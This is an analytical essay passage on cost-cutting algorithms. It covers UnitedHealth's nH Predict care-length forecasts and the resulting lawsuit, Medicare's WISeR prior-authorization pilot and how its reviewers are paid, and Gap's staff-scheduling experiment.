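Even by UnitedHealth's account, the forecast influences when someone asks whether a patient should leave. At least once, a physician also cited it to argue that a patient no longer qualified for coverage. In 2019, another insurer, Security Health Plan, was using naviHealth to manage the care of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. nH Predict estimated that she would need 16.6 days. According to records that STAT obtained, a naviHealth medical director cited that estimate in arguing against further coverage, and the insurer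 stopped paying on day 17. This happened before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and a single case can't show how common the practice was.

### From an average to a limit

STAT later reported that naviHealth had told its staff how closely stays should match the forecast. Staff were to keep them within 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and within 1% in 2023, according to internal documents described in the AI Incident Database. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, an award entry for the series, says that employees who strayed from the prediction risked losing their jobs. When employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's physicians deferred to the algorithm, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). Journalists drew these findings from documents and employees, and no court has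 ruled on them. UnitedHealth and naviHealth told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide.

An invented example shows why such a target matters. Ten patients look alike to the algorithm but turn out to need 8, 10, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 20, 24 and 34 days of care. A forecast of 17 days matches the group's average, although no patient needs exactly 17.

Suppose the insurer stops paying for every patient after day 17. Four patients lose 1, 3, 7 and 17 days of coverage, or 28 days in total. The other six still leave early, so the average covered stay drops to 14.2 days. At $500 a day, the insurer saves $14,000, and the four patients must pay that amount themselves or go without the care.

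If naviHealth applied the 1% target to each patient, a stay with a 17-day forecast would have to end within about four hours of the predicted time. But the award entry calls it an overall target, so the company may have averaged over many patients, which would be much less strict. The ten patients described above stay 17 days on average, so their coordinator would meet the target without shortening any stay. But the coordinator would have only 1.7 days of slack across all ten. If the patient who needs 34 days caught an infection and needed five more, another patient would have to leave early. STAT's reporters also said the target made no allowance for differences in patients' health.

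Shortened stays could distort later forecasts too. If the ten shortened stays went into the database, the next forecast for similar patients would be 14.2 days, and using that forecast as a limit would cut the average stay to 12.8 days. It isn't publicly known whether naviHealth's database works this way.

A more accurate algorithm would help with part of this problem because it could tell the 8-day patient from the 34-day one, but it couldn't foresee an infection on day 12. When one happens, somebody has to extend the stay, and a target that penalizes deviations from the forecast discourages that. If STAT's account is right, the target set the wrong objective.

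The best evidence in naviHealth's favour is a peer-reviewed study summarised in *The AIgorithm That Said No* (Dinerstein, 2026). With nH Predict, patients used 13% less care after leaving hospital, mainly because their nursing-home stays were shorter. The share of stays over 30 days dropped by 7.1 percentage points, or 56%. Deaths and hospital readmissions did not rise. The cuts were larger at for-profit nursing homes, which have more reason to prolong stays. The study's author concluded that the algorithm had reduced relatively low-value care.

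That is a plausible conclusion for many of these patients. But a limit shortens the longest stays most whether or not the extra days were necessary, so the pattern alone doesn't show which they were. Deaths and readmissions also leave out many harms. If a patient goes home unable to dress herself and her daughter leaves work to look after her, that counts as a good outcome on both measures.

### Refusals by year and insurer

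The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) has the most detailed figures on refusals. The subcommittee's majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The figures cover prior authorization requests for *post-acute care*, which is care in a nursing home, rehabilitation hospital or long-term hospital after a hospital stay. The figures don't cover stays that insurers cut short, as families accuse UnitedHealth of doing with nH Predict.

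| Share of requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth, nursing homes | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana, nursing homes | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, nursing homes | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| UnitedHealth, all post-acute care | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| Humana, all post-acute care | 20.7% | 20.2% | 22.1% | 24.6% |
| CVS, all post-acute care | 24.1% | 24.6% | 24.5% | 25.9% |

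(The last two rows are calculated from the report's figures for each type of facility.)

UnitedHealth's denial rate for nursing-home requests rose ninefold in three years, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth handled them. Over the same period, the denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the change, as with Alibaba's ratings.

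The other insurers' figures weaken the case against the algorithm, though. Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017, and in 2022 it refused nursing-home requests at half UnitedHealth's rate. CVS refused a larger share than either. UnitedHealth started out unusually lenient and ended up close to its competitors. Its refusal rate for rehabilitation hospitals also rose, from 43.6% to 71.4%, but UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict for those. If that is true, something else caused a good part of the increase.

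Other automation may have contributed. In 2021 a UnitedHealth committee tentatively approved a model that sorted requests into automatic approvals and cases for human review. Testing had shown faster reviews and more denials. According to the minutes, denials rose because of evidence that reviewers had previously missed. The model could well have made decisions more accurate, provided it was equally good at finding evidence in the patient's favour.

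The documents from CVS show the aim more clearly. While testing a model built to "Maximize Approvals", CVS found that the model approved too many cases the company thought it should deny. In 2022 CVS put off a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the effect on savings was "too large to move forward", a decision that a more accurate model wouldn't have changed.

### Testing the 90% error rate

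Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth claim that patients who appeal denials based on nH Predict win more than 90% of the time. Critics often cite this figure to say that the algorithm is wrong 90% of the time. According to The Hospitalist, the plaintiffs also claim that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

Suppose UnitedHealth issues 100,000 such denials. Patients appeal 200 of them and win 180, so the share of all denials shown to be wrong is

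0.002 × 0.90 = 0.0018, or 0.18%

Nobody has checked the other 99,800. The true error rate could be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%.

The 90% reversal rate is probably too high as an estimate for all denials, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But some of the worst mistakes may go unchallenged because the patient is too ill to appeal. A reversal also doesn't prove that the denial was wrong, since missing paperwork may have arrived in the meantime. KFF points out that an insurer may also reverse a denial to keep the case from an independent reviewer, because losing there would hurt the plan's public quality rating.

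More recent figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), and a companion report. The figures cover requests in June 2024 to 19 insurers with about 86% of Medicare Advantage members. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
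|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing home | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Insurers reversed about 17% of all their nursing-home denials, far more than the 0.18% from the lawsuit's numbers. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the nursing-home denials that patients appealed, according to a letter from two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). Because it reversed nearly all of these denials, UnitedHealth probably isn't reviewing requests carefully the first time.

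But nH Predict may have had nothing to do with these refusals. They concern admissions, and UnitedHealth says naviHealth had stopped using the tool for admissions a year earlier. There seem to be no comparable public figures for stays cut short.

A sample of denials, appealed or not, gives a better estimate of the error rate. The inspector general checked such a sample from 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules. The sample covered all kinds of care, so it is only weak evidence about nH Predict in particular. Still, 13% of Medicare Advantage denials would be tens of thousands of wrongful refusals a year.

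Low appeal rates also mean that wrong denials cost the insurer little, much as Air Canada's wrong answers cost it little because few customers made claims. Out of 100 refusals of nursing-home admission, about 83 stand. At $16,000 each, those stays would have cost around $1.3 million, although the insurer has to pay for some other care instead, and some of the refusals were surely right.

In late 2022 a UnitedHealth working group discussed using machine learning to flag cases likely to end in an appeal. An internal email described the goal as "making the correct decision early in the process". The Senate staff suspected that the company was targeting cases likely to be appealed rather than wrongful denials in general. The emails are consistent with either explanation. But the likelihood of an appeal is a poor proxy for the likelihood of a mistake, and a system trained to predict appeals would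 give the most careful review to the patients most likely to contest a denial.

### What patients bear in the meantime

Patients usually wait in hospital when their insurer refuses to approve post-acute care. That care started five to six days late on average after an initial denial, according to KFF, and many members pay a daily charge while in hospital. Among those who appealed a nursing-home denial, 17% waited ten days or more for a decision.

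When an insurer stops paying for a nursing-home stay partway through, the patient must leave or pay. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. nH Predict estimated a stay of 15 days, and UnitedHealth stopped paying soon after. She couldn't get to the bathroom on her own, so her daughter kept her in the nursing home until late October, and the bill came to almost $40,000. UnitedHealth rejected her first appeal and an outside reviewer rejected her second. In November a judge ruled that UnitedHealth should pay for her treatment in full.

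Frances Walter also won, but it took more than a year. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, had about 19 days of coverage, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

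Lawyers and journalists publicized these cases because they were shocking, so they don't show what usually happens, but they illustrate how the patient carries the risk during a dispute. If the insurer wins, it pays nothing more, and if it loses, it pays roughly what it would have paid anyway. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes a patient who lost two appeals and whose insurer agreed to pay just before the third hearing. Settling that late costs the insurer little and avoids a ruling against it.

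### The lawsuit so far

Lokken's family and another family sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They want to represent everyone who lost benefits because of nH Predict. They allege that the company used the algorithm in place of physicians' judgement and disciplined employees who departed from its predictions.

On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith under the contract. UnitedHealth's coverage documents promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions, so the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. In June the judge confirmed that the case was limited to the terms of those documents. The court won't decide whether each patient needed more care, so even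 a win for the families would not establish an error rate.

UnitedHealth then asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians. The court refused in September 2025, and on March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of records, some going back to January 2017. A summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, says the older records will make it possible to compare policies and staff incentives before and after the company began using the algorithm.

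The order covers all documents discussing nH Predict, the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, and the pay and performance reviews of coordinators and medical directors. The judge refused the families' request for the algorithm's source code, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The pay records are probably more useful in this dispute than the code, which would show how nH Predict makes a forecast but not what happened to an employee who ignored it.

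The case was still going on in late September 2026, according to Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry. Humana faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict.

### Rules on who decides

Cigna, another large insurer, is fighting a lawsuit over a system called PxDx. According to the complaint, the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. If the allegation is true, a doctor was formally responsible for each refusal but had no time to read the medical file, so nobody considered the individual patient.

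This makes effective rules hard to write. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have been allowed to refuse a particular kind of post-acute care only if the patient doesn't meet traditional Medicare's criteria for it. They may apply their own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete. In February 2024 the Medicare agency added that an algorithm may help predict a patient's length of stay, but the decision must be based on that patient's circumstances.

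The Senate staff objected that the agency had not explained how insurers should keep the prediction from influencing the decision. They recommended that insurers disclose how they use such tools. The agency had already turned down a similar request from commenters, saying that the extra work for insurers would outweigh the value.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act allows only physicians and other qualified clinicians to refuse coverage on medical grounds. State laws like this probably do little for patients assessed with nH Predict, because the Medicare Act overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. They matter more for people with other private insurance, but their effect on refusals is unclear.

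The early evidence on the federal rules is mixed. UnitedHealth refused 12.6% of nursing-home requests in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024, five months after the rules took effect. At the 2022 number of requests, that rise works out to about 800 extra refusals a year, not the thousands that the senators warn of in their letter. Meanwhile, UnitedHealth's refusal rate fell from 71% to 66% for rehabilitation hospitals and from 84% to 71% for long-term hospitals. At Humana and CVS, the rates for both types of hospital rose, judging by the 2024 figures in Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

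One month of data is a weak test, and the data are now old. An industry group, the Better Medicare Alliance, replied that the figures date from before insurers promised to require fewer authorizations and decide faster (statement in Fierce Healthcare's *OIG*). The Medicare agency began a pilot in 2026 to collect data on refusals by type of service, and expects to require reporting from 2027. KFF thinks those figures won't be available for several years.

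## Medicare's WISeR pilot: reviewers paid from the spending they prevent

A Medicare Advantage insurer such as UnitedHealth gains when it refuses care, but the contractors who check bills from doctors and hospitals for traditional Medicare get nothing extra for a refusal. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, brought a similar incentive to traditional Medicare in six states through a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Technology companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should cover certain treatments, and CMS pays them a share of what their refusals save.

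Outsiders have had to piece together UnitedHealth's incentives from leaked documents and court filings. CMS has published WISeR's payment formula, so anyone can work out which refusals earn the reviewers money.

### How the reviews work

The pilot began with 13 services, including spinal steroid injections for back pain, fusion of the neck bones, "clean-out" surgery for arthritic knees, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. CMS chose services with published coverage rules and tried to leave out any that could be dangerous to delay. About 207,500 people in the six states had at least one of these treatments in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

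A different company reviews requests in each state: Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Zyter in Arizona, Virtix Health in Washington, Cohere Health in Texas and Humata Health in Oklahoma.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes two options for doctors. They can request prior authorization, and the company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. Or they can treat the patient first and send the bill. Medicare's regional claims contractor then holds the bill while the company asks for the medical records. The doctor has 45 days to send them, and the company decides within three days of getting them. A doctor who treats first may never get paid for the work.

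Software may approve a request, but a licensed clinician must review every refusal. This makes sense because a wrong approval costs Medicare money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient in pain. CMS wants automatic approvals "wherever possible", according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

### What one refusal pays

For a refused prior authorization request, the company receives

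payment = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

B is the regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare recently paid in that state when a patient received the service, excluding the patient's share. The discount d is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's ordinary contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it because Medicare would have saved that money anyway. The payment rate is 25% for every service. The quality multiplier q is 100% for companies that score at least 85 out of 100 on accuracy, timeliness and other measures, 95% for scores from 60 to 84, and 90% below that.

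Implanting a nerve stimulator makes a good example because it is expensive. KFF puts the average Medicare payment for stimulator services at $17,200 nationwide, which can stand in for the benchmark. For the discount, CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) uses 3% as an illustration. A company with a good quality score would then earn

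$17,200 × 0.97 × 0.25 × 1.00 = $4,171

A company with the worst possible score would still earn $3,754. Companies earn nothing for approvals, so one that approved every request would have costs and no income.

If the doctor treated first, the company gets 25% of what Medicare would have paid on the actual bill, with the same two adjustments.

A WISeR company gets about a quarter of the saving, so it has less incentive to refuse each treatment than the contractor in Hart and colleagues' model, which keeps all of it. But an insurer that wrongly refuses an injection may later have to pay for the patient's surgery, whereas Medicare would pay for the surgery if a WISeR company made the same mistake.

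### What the safeguards correct and what they leave

CMS says several safeguards discourage wrong refusals. The table shows how they change the company's payment in the stimulator example.

| What happens after the refusal | Company's payment |
|---|---|
| Doctor resubmits within 120 days and gets approval | None |
| Doctor resubmits within 120 days and gets another refusal | $4,171, once |
| Doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal over the bill | None, or CMS takes the $4,171 back |
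| Patient or doctor gives up | $4,171 |
| Doctor asks again after 120 days and gets approval | $4,171, judging by the guide's wording |

The last row looks like a loophole. According to the guide, an approval cancels the reviewer's payment for an earlier refusal only if the doctor resubmitted within 120 days. If the doctor resubmits later and the treatment is approved, Medicare apparently pays for the treatment and the reviewer still keeps the payment for refusing it.

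Medicare pays a company only once per patient and service, so the company can't earn three payments by refusing the same request three times, but it can still earn one for the first refusal. A request made after 120 days counts as new, as does a request from a different doctor, so the same patient can still bring in a second payment.

*Unlimited resubmissions.* The company has to review each resubmission at its own expense, which gives it a reason to get the decision right the first time. This safeguard is weakest for the most expensive treatments. Suppose, hypothetically, that approving a request costs the company almost nothing, while refusing it and then reviewing a resubmission costs $200 in clinicians' time. For a treatment with a $300 benchmark, a refusal earns at most about $73, so a doubtful refusal isn't worth making. For the stimulator, refusing is profitable on average even if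 only 5% of the refusals stand.

Medicare takes back the company's payment if the doctor or patient appeals successfully, but they can appeal only a refused bill, not a refused request. After a refused request, the doctor first has to warn the patient in writing that Medicare isn't expected to pay, then perform the treatment knowing that Medicare will reject the bill. Few people will go ahead with a $17,200 procedure on those terms. Recoupment probably works better when the doctor treated the patient before any review, because the bill is then worth appealing. Even then, the company gives up its payment but owes no fine.

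The human review rule prevents a computer from refusing care by itself, but the clinician who reviews the request works for the company that profits from the refusal. Companies may also refuse a request for technical errors. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says that companies are paid for a refusal only if the request fails Medicare's coverage criteria, but its more detailed list of payment conditions doesn't clearly exclude refusals for technical errors.

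CMS audits samples of decisions against Medicare's rules, and mistakes lower the company's quality score. Audits matter more than the other safeguards because they can catch a wrong refusal that nobody contests. But the automatic penalty is small. The lowest multiplier is 0.9, so a company with 100 paid refusals could make up for it with 12 more of the same value (112 × 0.9 = 100.8). CMS can also withhold payments or expel a company from the pilot, which is probably a much stronger deterrent as long as companies believe CMS would do so.

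CMS also lets companies exempt doctors from review for at least a year if the doctors have made at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved. Companies may set a lower threshold, and Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* sets it at 80%. Exempting a doctor whose requests are nearly always approved costs a company little, because it earns nothing from approvals. But at 80%, Virtix gives up the chance to refuse up to a fifth of some doctors' requests, which a company interested only in refusals wouldn't do.

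Only audits and the human review protect a patient who gives up. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old who raises cattle in rural Oklahoma. He used to drive two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for an injection in his spine. On one of these trips, in February 2026, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to return about a month later. His clinic then wanted him to come a third time to fill out a form about how he felt, but he hadn't gone.

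Tahir doesn't report that anyone refused Curry's treatment. But if a missing form led to a refusal and the patient didn't pursue it, the company could earn its share. CMS pays the same for refusing an injection that a patient didn't need as for refusing one to a patient who couldn't face another five hours on the road. The failure is in the objective the company is paid to meet, so it would remain even if the AI judged medical need perfectly. The company would still have no financial reason to help a patient complete the paperwork.

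### Fewer procedures in the pilot states

The best evidence on the pilot's effects comes from Neprash and Barnett's October 2026 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*. They used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country during the pilot's first six months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the main figures.

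| Change in use | Pilot states | Other states | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections in the spine | −7% | +14% | −18% |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% | −19% |
| Services planned for the pilot but never included | −2% | +5% | −7% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Levin-Scherz gives relative drops of about 15% and 20% for the first two rows, presumably after statistical adjustments.

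The third row is a check on whether something else, such as a weak local economy, reduced medical care in the pilot states. If it had, the services that CMS left out should have fallen by about as much as the others. They fell much less, and the difference from other states was not statistically significant. But the check isn't very strong. The two postponed services that KFF lists, deep brain stimulation and a procedure for narrowing of the spine, together make up less than 1% of spending on the services CMS had planned to include in the pilot. If the 7% gap was real and affected every service, the pilot's own effect would be closer to 13% for both groups.

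But the effect on people in the pilot may be larger than these figures suggest, because the records also cover patients with other insurance. If half of all spinal injections went to people outside traditional Medicare and their treatment didn't change, a 15% overall drop would mean a 30% drop for people in traditional Medicare.

The effect faded between the first quarter and the second. Doctors may have learned which documents the companies wanted, or patients may have received treatment in the second quarter that they had missed in the first. The early technical problems may also have delayed some care. Exempting doctors from review can't explain why the effect faded, since the first exemptions didn't start until July.

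Neprash and Barnett couldn't determine whether the avoided procedures would have been wasteful. A count of injections doesn't show whether patients who went without one recovered or took opioids instead. CMS said before the launch that it might track later surgery, prescriptions for pain medication, emergency visits and deaths, which would help answer the question. In June 2026 House Democrats complained that CMS had not yet released comprehensive data on the pilot (letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

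### Start-up failures and the effect of the payments

Many of the problems in the first months had little to do with the payment formula. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for CMS's records in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages in September. In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced over 800 more pages in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

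According to these records, Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not fully functional and needed more testing. CMS did not delay the launch. Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software was ready, calling this "the only path available". That plan meant giving up its income from refusals, so greed is a poor explanation for the early trouble in Ohio.

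Medical providers who answered a survey in March 2026 described patients in Ohio crying in pain while their procedures were on hold. One provider reported waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that Medicare's claims system must create for each request. The claims contractor passes this number to the reviewing company, which sends it to the doctor. In some states, contractors also rejected authorization numbers that the companies had issued, according to RISE's *Medicare WISeR prior authorization pilot program causing care delays*.

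CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March, which Hanson describes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*:

- Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes.
- Zyter had sent no decision letters at all. It blamed technical problems and said it had joined the pilot about a month after the others.
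- Innovaccer's website for requests still wasn't working on February 5, a month after the original deadline. CMS threatened to withhold payments.
- Virtix had sent blank or incomplete decision letters, and CMS wrote of "denial patterns that raise questions".

The payment formula gives companies no direct reason to delay. They earn nothing from an unanswered request, and slow answers lower their quality score. But the incentive to be fast is weak, because even the lowest score reduces a company's payments by only 10%. A company might reasonably decide that hiring more reviewers would cost more than that.

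The causes of the refusals and poor explanations are harder to identify. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. A company that profits from refusals might well do this, but a careful company might also do it if it received badly documented requests from doctors who had never needed approval before. Blank letters could be a software fault, but they also benefit the company by making a successful resubmission less likely.

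Refusal rates for each service, which CMS should have, could help show whether refusals come mainly from the way companies are paid or from poor paperwork. If the payments drive refusals, companies should be stricter about borderline requests for a $17,200 stimulator than for a cheap injection. If poor paperwork is the main cause, refusals should fall as doctors learn the rules, whatever the price of the treatment.

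Some of the most detailed reports of delays come from Washington, where the state hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April 2026. Approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to complete within about two weeks, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. At the University of Washington's medical system, answers took 15 to 20 days on average, and almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections. Hospitals also said they had added staff to handle the requests. Hospitals have a financial interest in these procedures, and Cantwell opposes the pilot. But CMS's own letters describe similar problems, so the delays were probably real, at least in the spring.

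One of the Washington patients was Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman with severe back pain. His request for an injection was refused on March 4 and approved on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first application. In the meantime he couldn't drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise. Virtix should have earned nothing from the refusal because the approval came within 120 days, but it could have collected its share if Edgerly had given up in March.

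The payment formula includes neither Edgerly's lost weeks nor the hospitals' extra staff costs. Both are examples of risk transfer that would make the pilot look cheaper than it is.

### The case for the pilot

Traditional Medicare pays for a lot of treatment that doesn't help. Congress's Medicare advisers estimated that the program spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary surgery exposes patients to pain, bleeding and infection, so correctly refusing to cover it can benefit patients as well as taxpayers.

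Spending on skin substitutes clearly needs some control. Medicare paid $510 million for them in 2019 and $10.3 billion in 2024, which was 83% of its spending on all the services KFF examined. The average price per treatment rose from $2,300 to $21,200 over that period, while use per person rose by only 84%. Reviewing requests can reduce use but doesn't lower prices. CMS dealt with the price separately, by setting a nationwide rate in January 2026 of $127.28 per square centimetre for most uses, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. It expects this to cut spending on skin substitutes by almost 90%.

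Spending on the other services was about $2 billion nationwide in 2024 and had barely grown since 2019. The six states have roughly a fifth of the patients, so their share would be about $400 million. A 20% drop would save around $80 million a year before CMS pays the companies. That is very little compared with the roughly $230 billion Medicare spends each year on doctors' services and other outpatient care.

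CMS also has evidence that prior authorization can work. It had already required approval for a few outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections. By CMS's figures, half-yearly spending on a group of these fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. A separate evaluation of prior authorization for regular, non-emergency ambulance trips found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths.

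However, this evidence supports reviewing requests, not paying reviewers to refuse them. Medicare's ordinary contractors handle prior authorization for such services, and CMS pays them based on what the review work costs, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), from Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). CMS could have hired the same technology companies for a fixed fee per request and paid a bonus for decisions that an independent auditor agreed with. The companies would then have earned nothing extra when patients gave up.

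The best argument for paying reviewers a share of the savings is that a fixed fee gives them little reason to look hard for waste or invest in better software. Companies paid a share also bear the financial risk if they find nothing to refuse. These are real advantages, but CMS could test them by paying a fixed fee in some states and a share of the savings in others. Because all six states use the same payment formula, separating the effect of the reviews from the effect of the payments will be hard even in a good evaluation.

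The USC Schaeffer Center notes that the pilot could steer patients away from unnecessary treatment but could also delay care they need. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, argues that the pilot creates barriers instead of reducing waste. An internal planning document from June 2025, which EFF obtained, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions to the pilot. If CMS added them, delays could do far more harm than a late injection for back pain.

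### Congress and the December spending bill

GAO decided on May 12, 2026 that CMS should have sent Congress the notice creating WISeR before the notice took effect. GAO found that the notice imposed new requirements on doctors and could change whether Medicare paid their claims, so it rejected the health department's argument that the notice was only guidance.

The decision gave opponents a faster way to force a vote, because Congress can use special procedures to overturn such a rule. In July, Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, tried to bring a repeal to the floor and lost 46 to 50. The vote split along party lines, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

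House Republicans have been less united behind the pilot. In June the House Appropriations Committee, which they control, approved a spending bill that would ban federal money for WISeR and any similar programme in traditional Medicare. The committee had adopted a similar ban in September 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law. The 2026 bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that kept the pilot running.

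That law expires on December 11, 2026. On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards a package that would combine another temporary spending measure with the annual defence bill and other priorities (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Negotiators hadn't yet released the text. Another temporary measure would probably leave WISeR running unless lawmakers added the ban.

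Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, and a House Democratic task force has recommended ending the pilot. President Trump, whose administration created it, could veto a repeal, but a ban inside a large spending bill would be harder for him to reject.

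## Shift scheduling at Gap stores: what minimising labour hours cost in sales

An experiment at the clothing chain Gap suggests that the company's scheduling was reducing its sales without head office noticing, even though cost cutting ought to be safer in retail than in the WISeR programme. A shop that cuts too many staff hours should lose money itself, because customers who can't find help leave without buying, whereas the patient suffers most of the harm when a WISeR company wrongly refuses a treatment.

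Gap planned its shifts with a form of *algorithmic management*, which is software that schedules, directs, pays or disciplines workers. Uber's pay system is another example. Such software doesn't have to use AI. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) counts any software that fully or partly automates tasks traditionally done by managers. Gap used scheduling software from the 2010s, so the experiment doesn't show how well a current AI system would do the same job.

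### How the software builds a schedule

Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, describe the usual steps in retail:

1. The finance department looks up the store's sales or customer traffic in the same week of the previous year and adjusts the number for business trends and the weather.
2. A formula converts the expected sales into hours of labour, which become the store's budget for the week.
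3. The software gives hours to full-time workers first and spreads the rest over part-timers, according to when they said they were available.
4. The store manager edits the schedule, and often has to change it again after posting it.

Many retailers also let software alter shifts frequently as the demand forecast changes. Until October 2015, Gap stores could use on-call shifts, which a manager could cancel a few hours before they started. Managers had good reason to stay within their budgeted hours, because if a store used too many, the whole district got an email with that store highlighted in red.

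The calculation includes expected sales and the staff hours needed to handle them. It leaves out sales lost because too few staff were working, the cost of replacing people who quit, and the time managers spend fixing schedules. It also treats workers as interchangeable, so someone who knows the stock counts the same as someone hired last week.

Some of the harm falls on workers and doesn't appear in the company's accounts. A typical Gap part-timer worked about 15 hours a week, with a standard deviation of roughly 6 hours, so their pay varied too. Almost half of part-timers had a second job, which made it harder for Gap to call them in.

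Suppose a store saves $60 in wages by dropping a four-hour shift, and customers then spend $200 less. If the store keeps 40% of each sale after paying for the clothes, it has lost $80 to save $60, but only the saving appears in its accounts. Next year's sales forecast also starts $200 too low. At Gap's average of $125 in sales per hour of labour, that could cut another 1.6 hours from the budget. A more accurate forecast wouldn't help, because it would still predict the sales of an understaffed store.

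### The experiment

Williams and colleagues ran the experiment from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores, 15 around San Francisco and 13 around Chicago. Three stores had helped test the new practices and stayed in the treatment group. The researchers randomly assigned the other 25, which brought the totals to 19 treatment stores and 9 control stores. Managers agreed to take part before they knew their group.

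Gap had just ended on-call shifts and begun requiring two weeks' notice of schedules in all its American stores. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of those two changes. It tested five further practices:

- Workers could swap shifts through an app without involving a manager.
- Shifts had standard start and end times.
- Managers tried to give each worker the same days and times every week.
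- A core group of part-timers got a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week.
- Thirteen of the 19 treatment stores got extra staff at times when they seemed to be losing sales for lack of them.

To do this, managers more often than not overrode part or all of the software's schedule.

Schedules became only slightly more stable. With the new practices, start or end times differed from the posted schedule in 41% of shifts, compared with 46% without them. Workers were no more likely to be scheduled for the same days each week.

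Williams and colleagues estimated that median sales rose by 7%. They put the extra revenue at $4,363 per store per week, or $2.9 million for 19 stores over 35 weeks. The extra staff cost $31,200. This comparison uses revenue rather than profit, and it leaves out the time managers and staff spent on the launch.

The extra staff probably explain only a small part of the gain. The $31,200 comes to $2,400 for each of the 13 stores. At an assumed $12 an hour, that would pay for one extra person to work four hours a day for about seven weeks.

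### How much to trust the numbers

The later journal paper, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, gives a much smaller effect on sales but almost the same effect on productivity.

| Estimated effect | 2018 report | Journal paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +7% (median) | +3.3% |
| Labour used | Not given | −1.8% |
| Sales per hour of labour | +5% | +5.1% |

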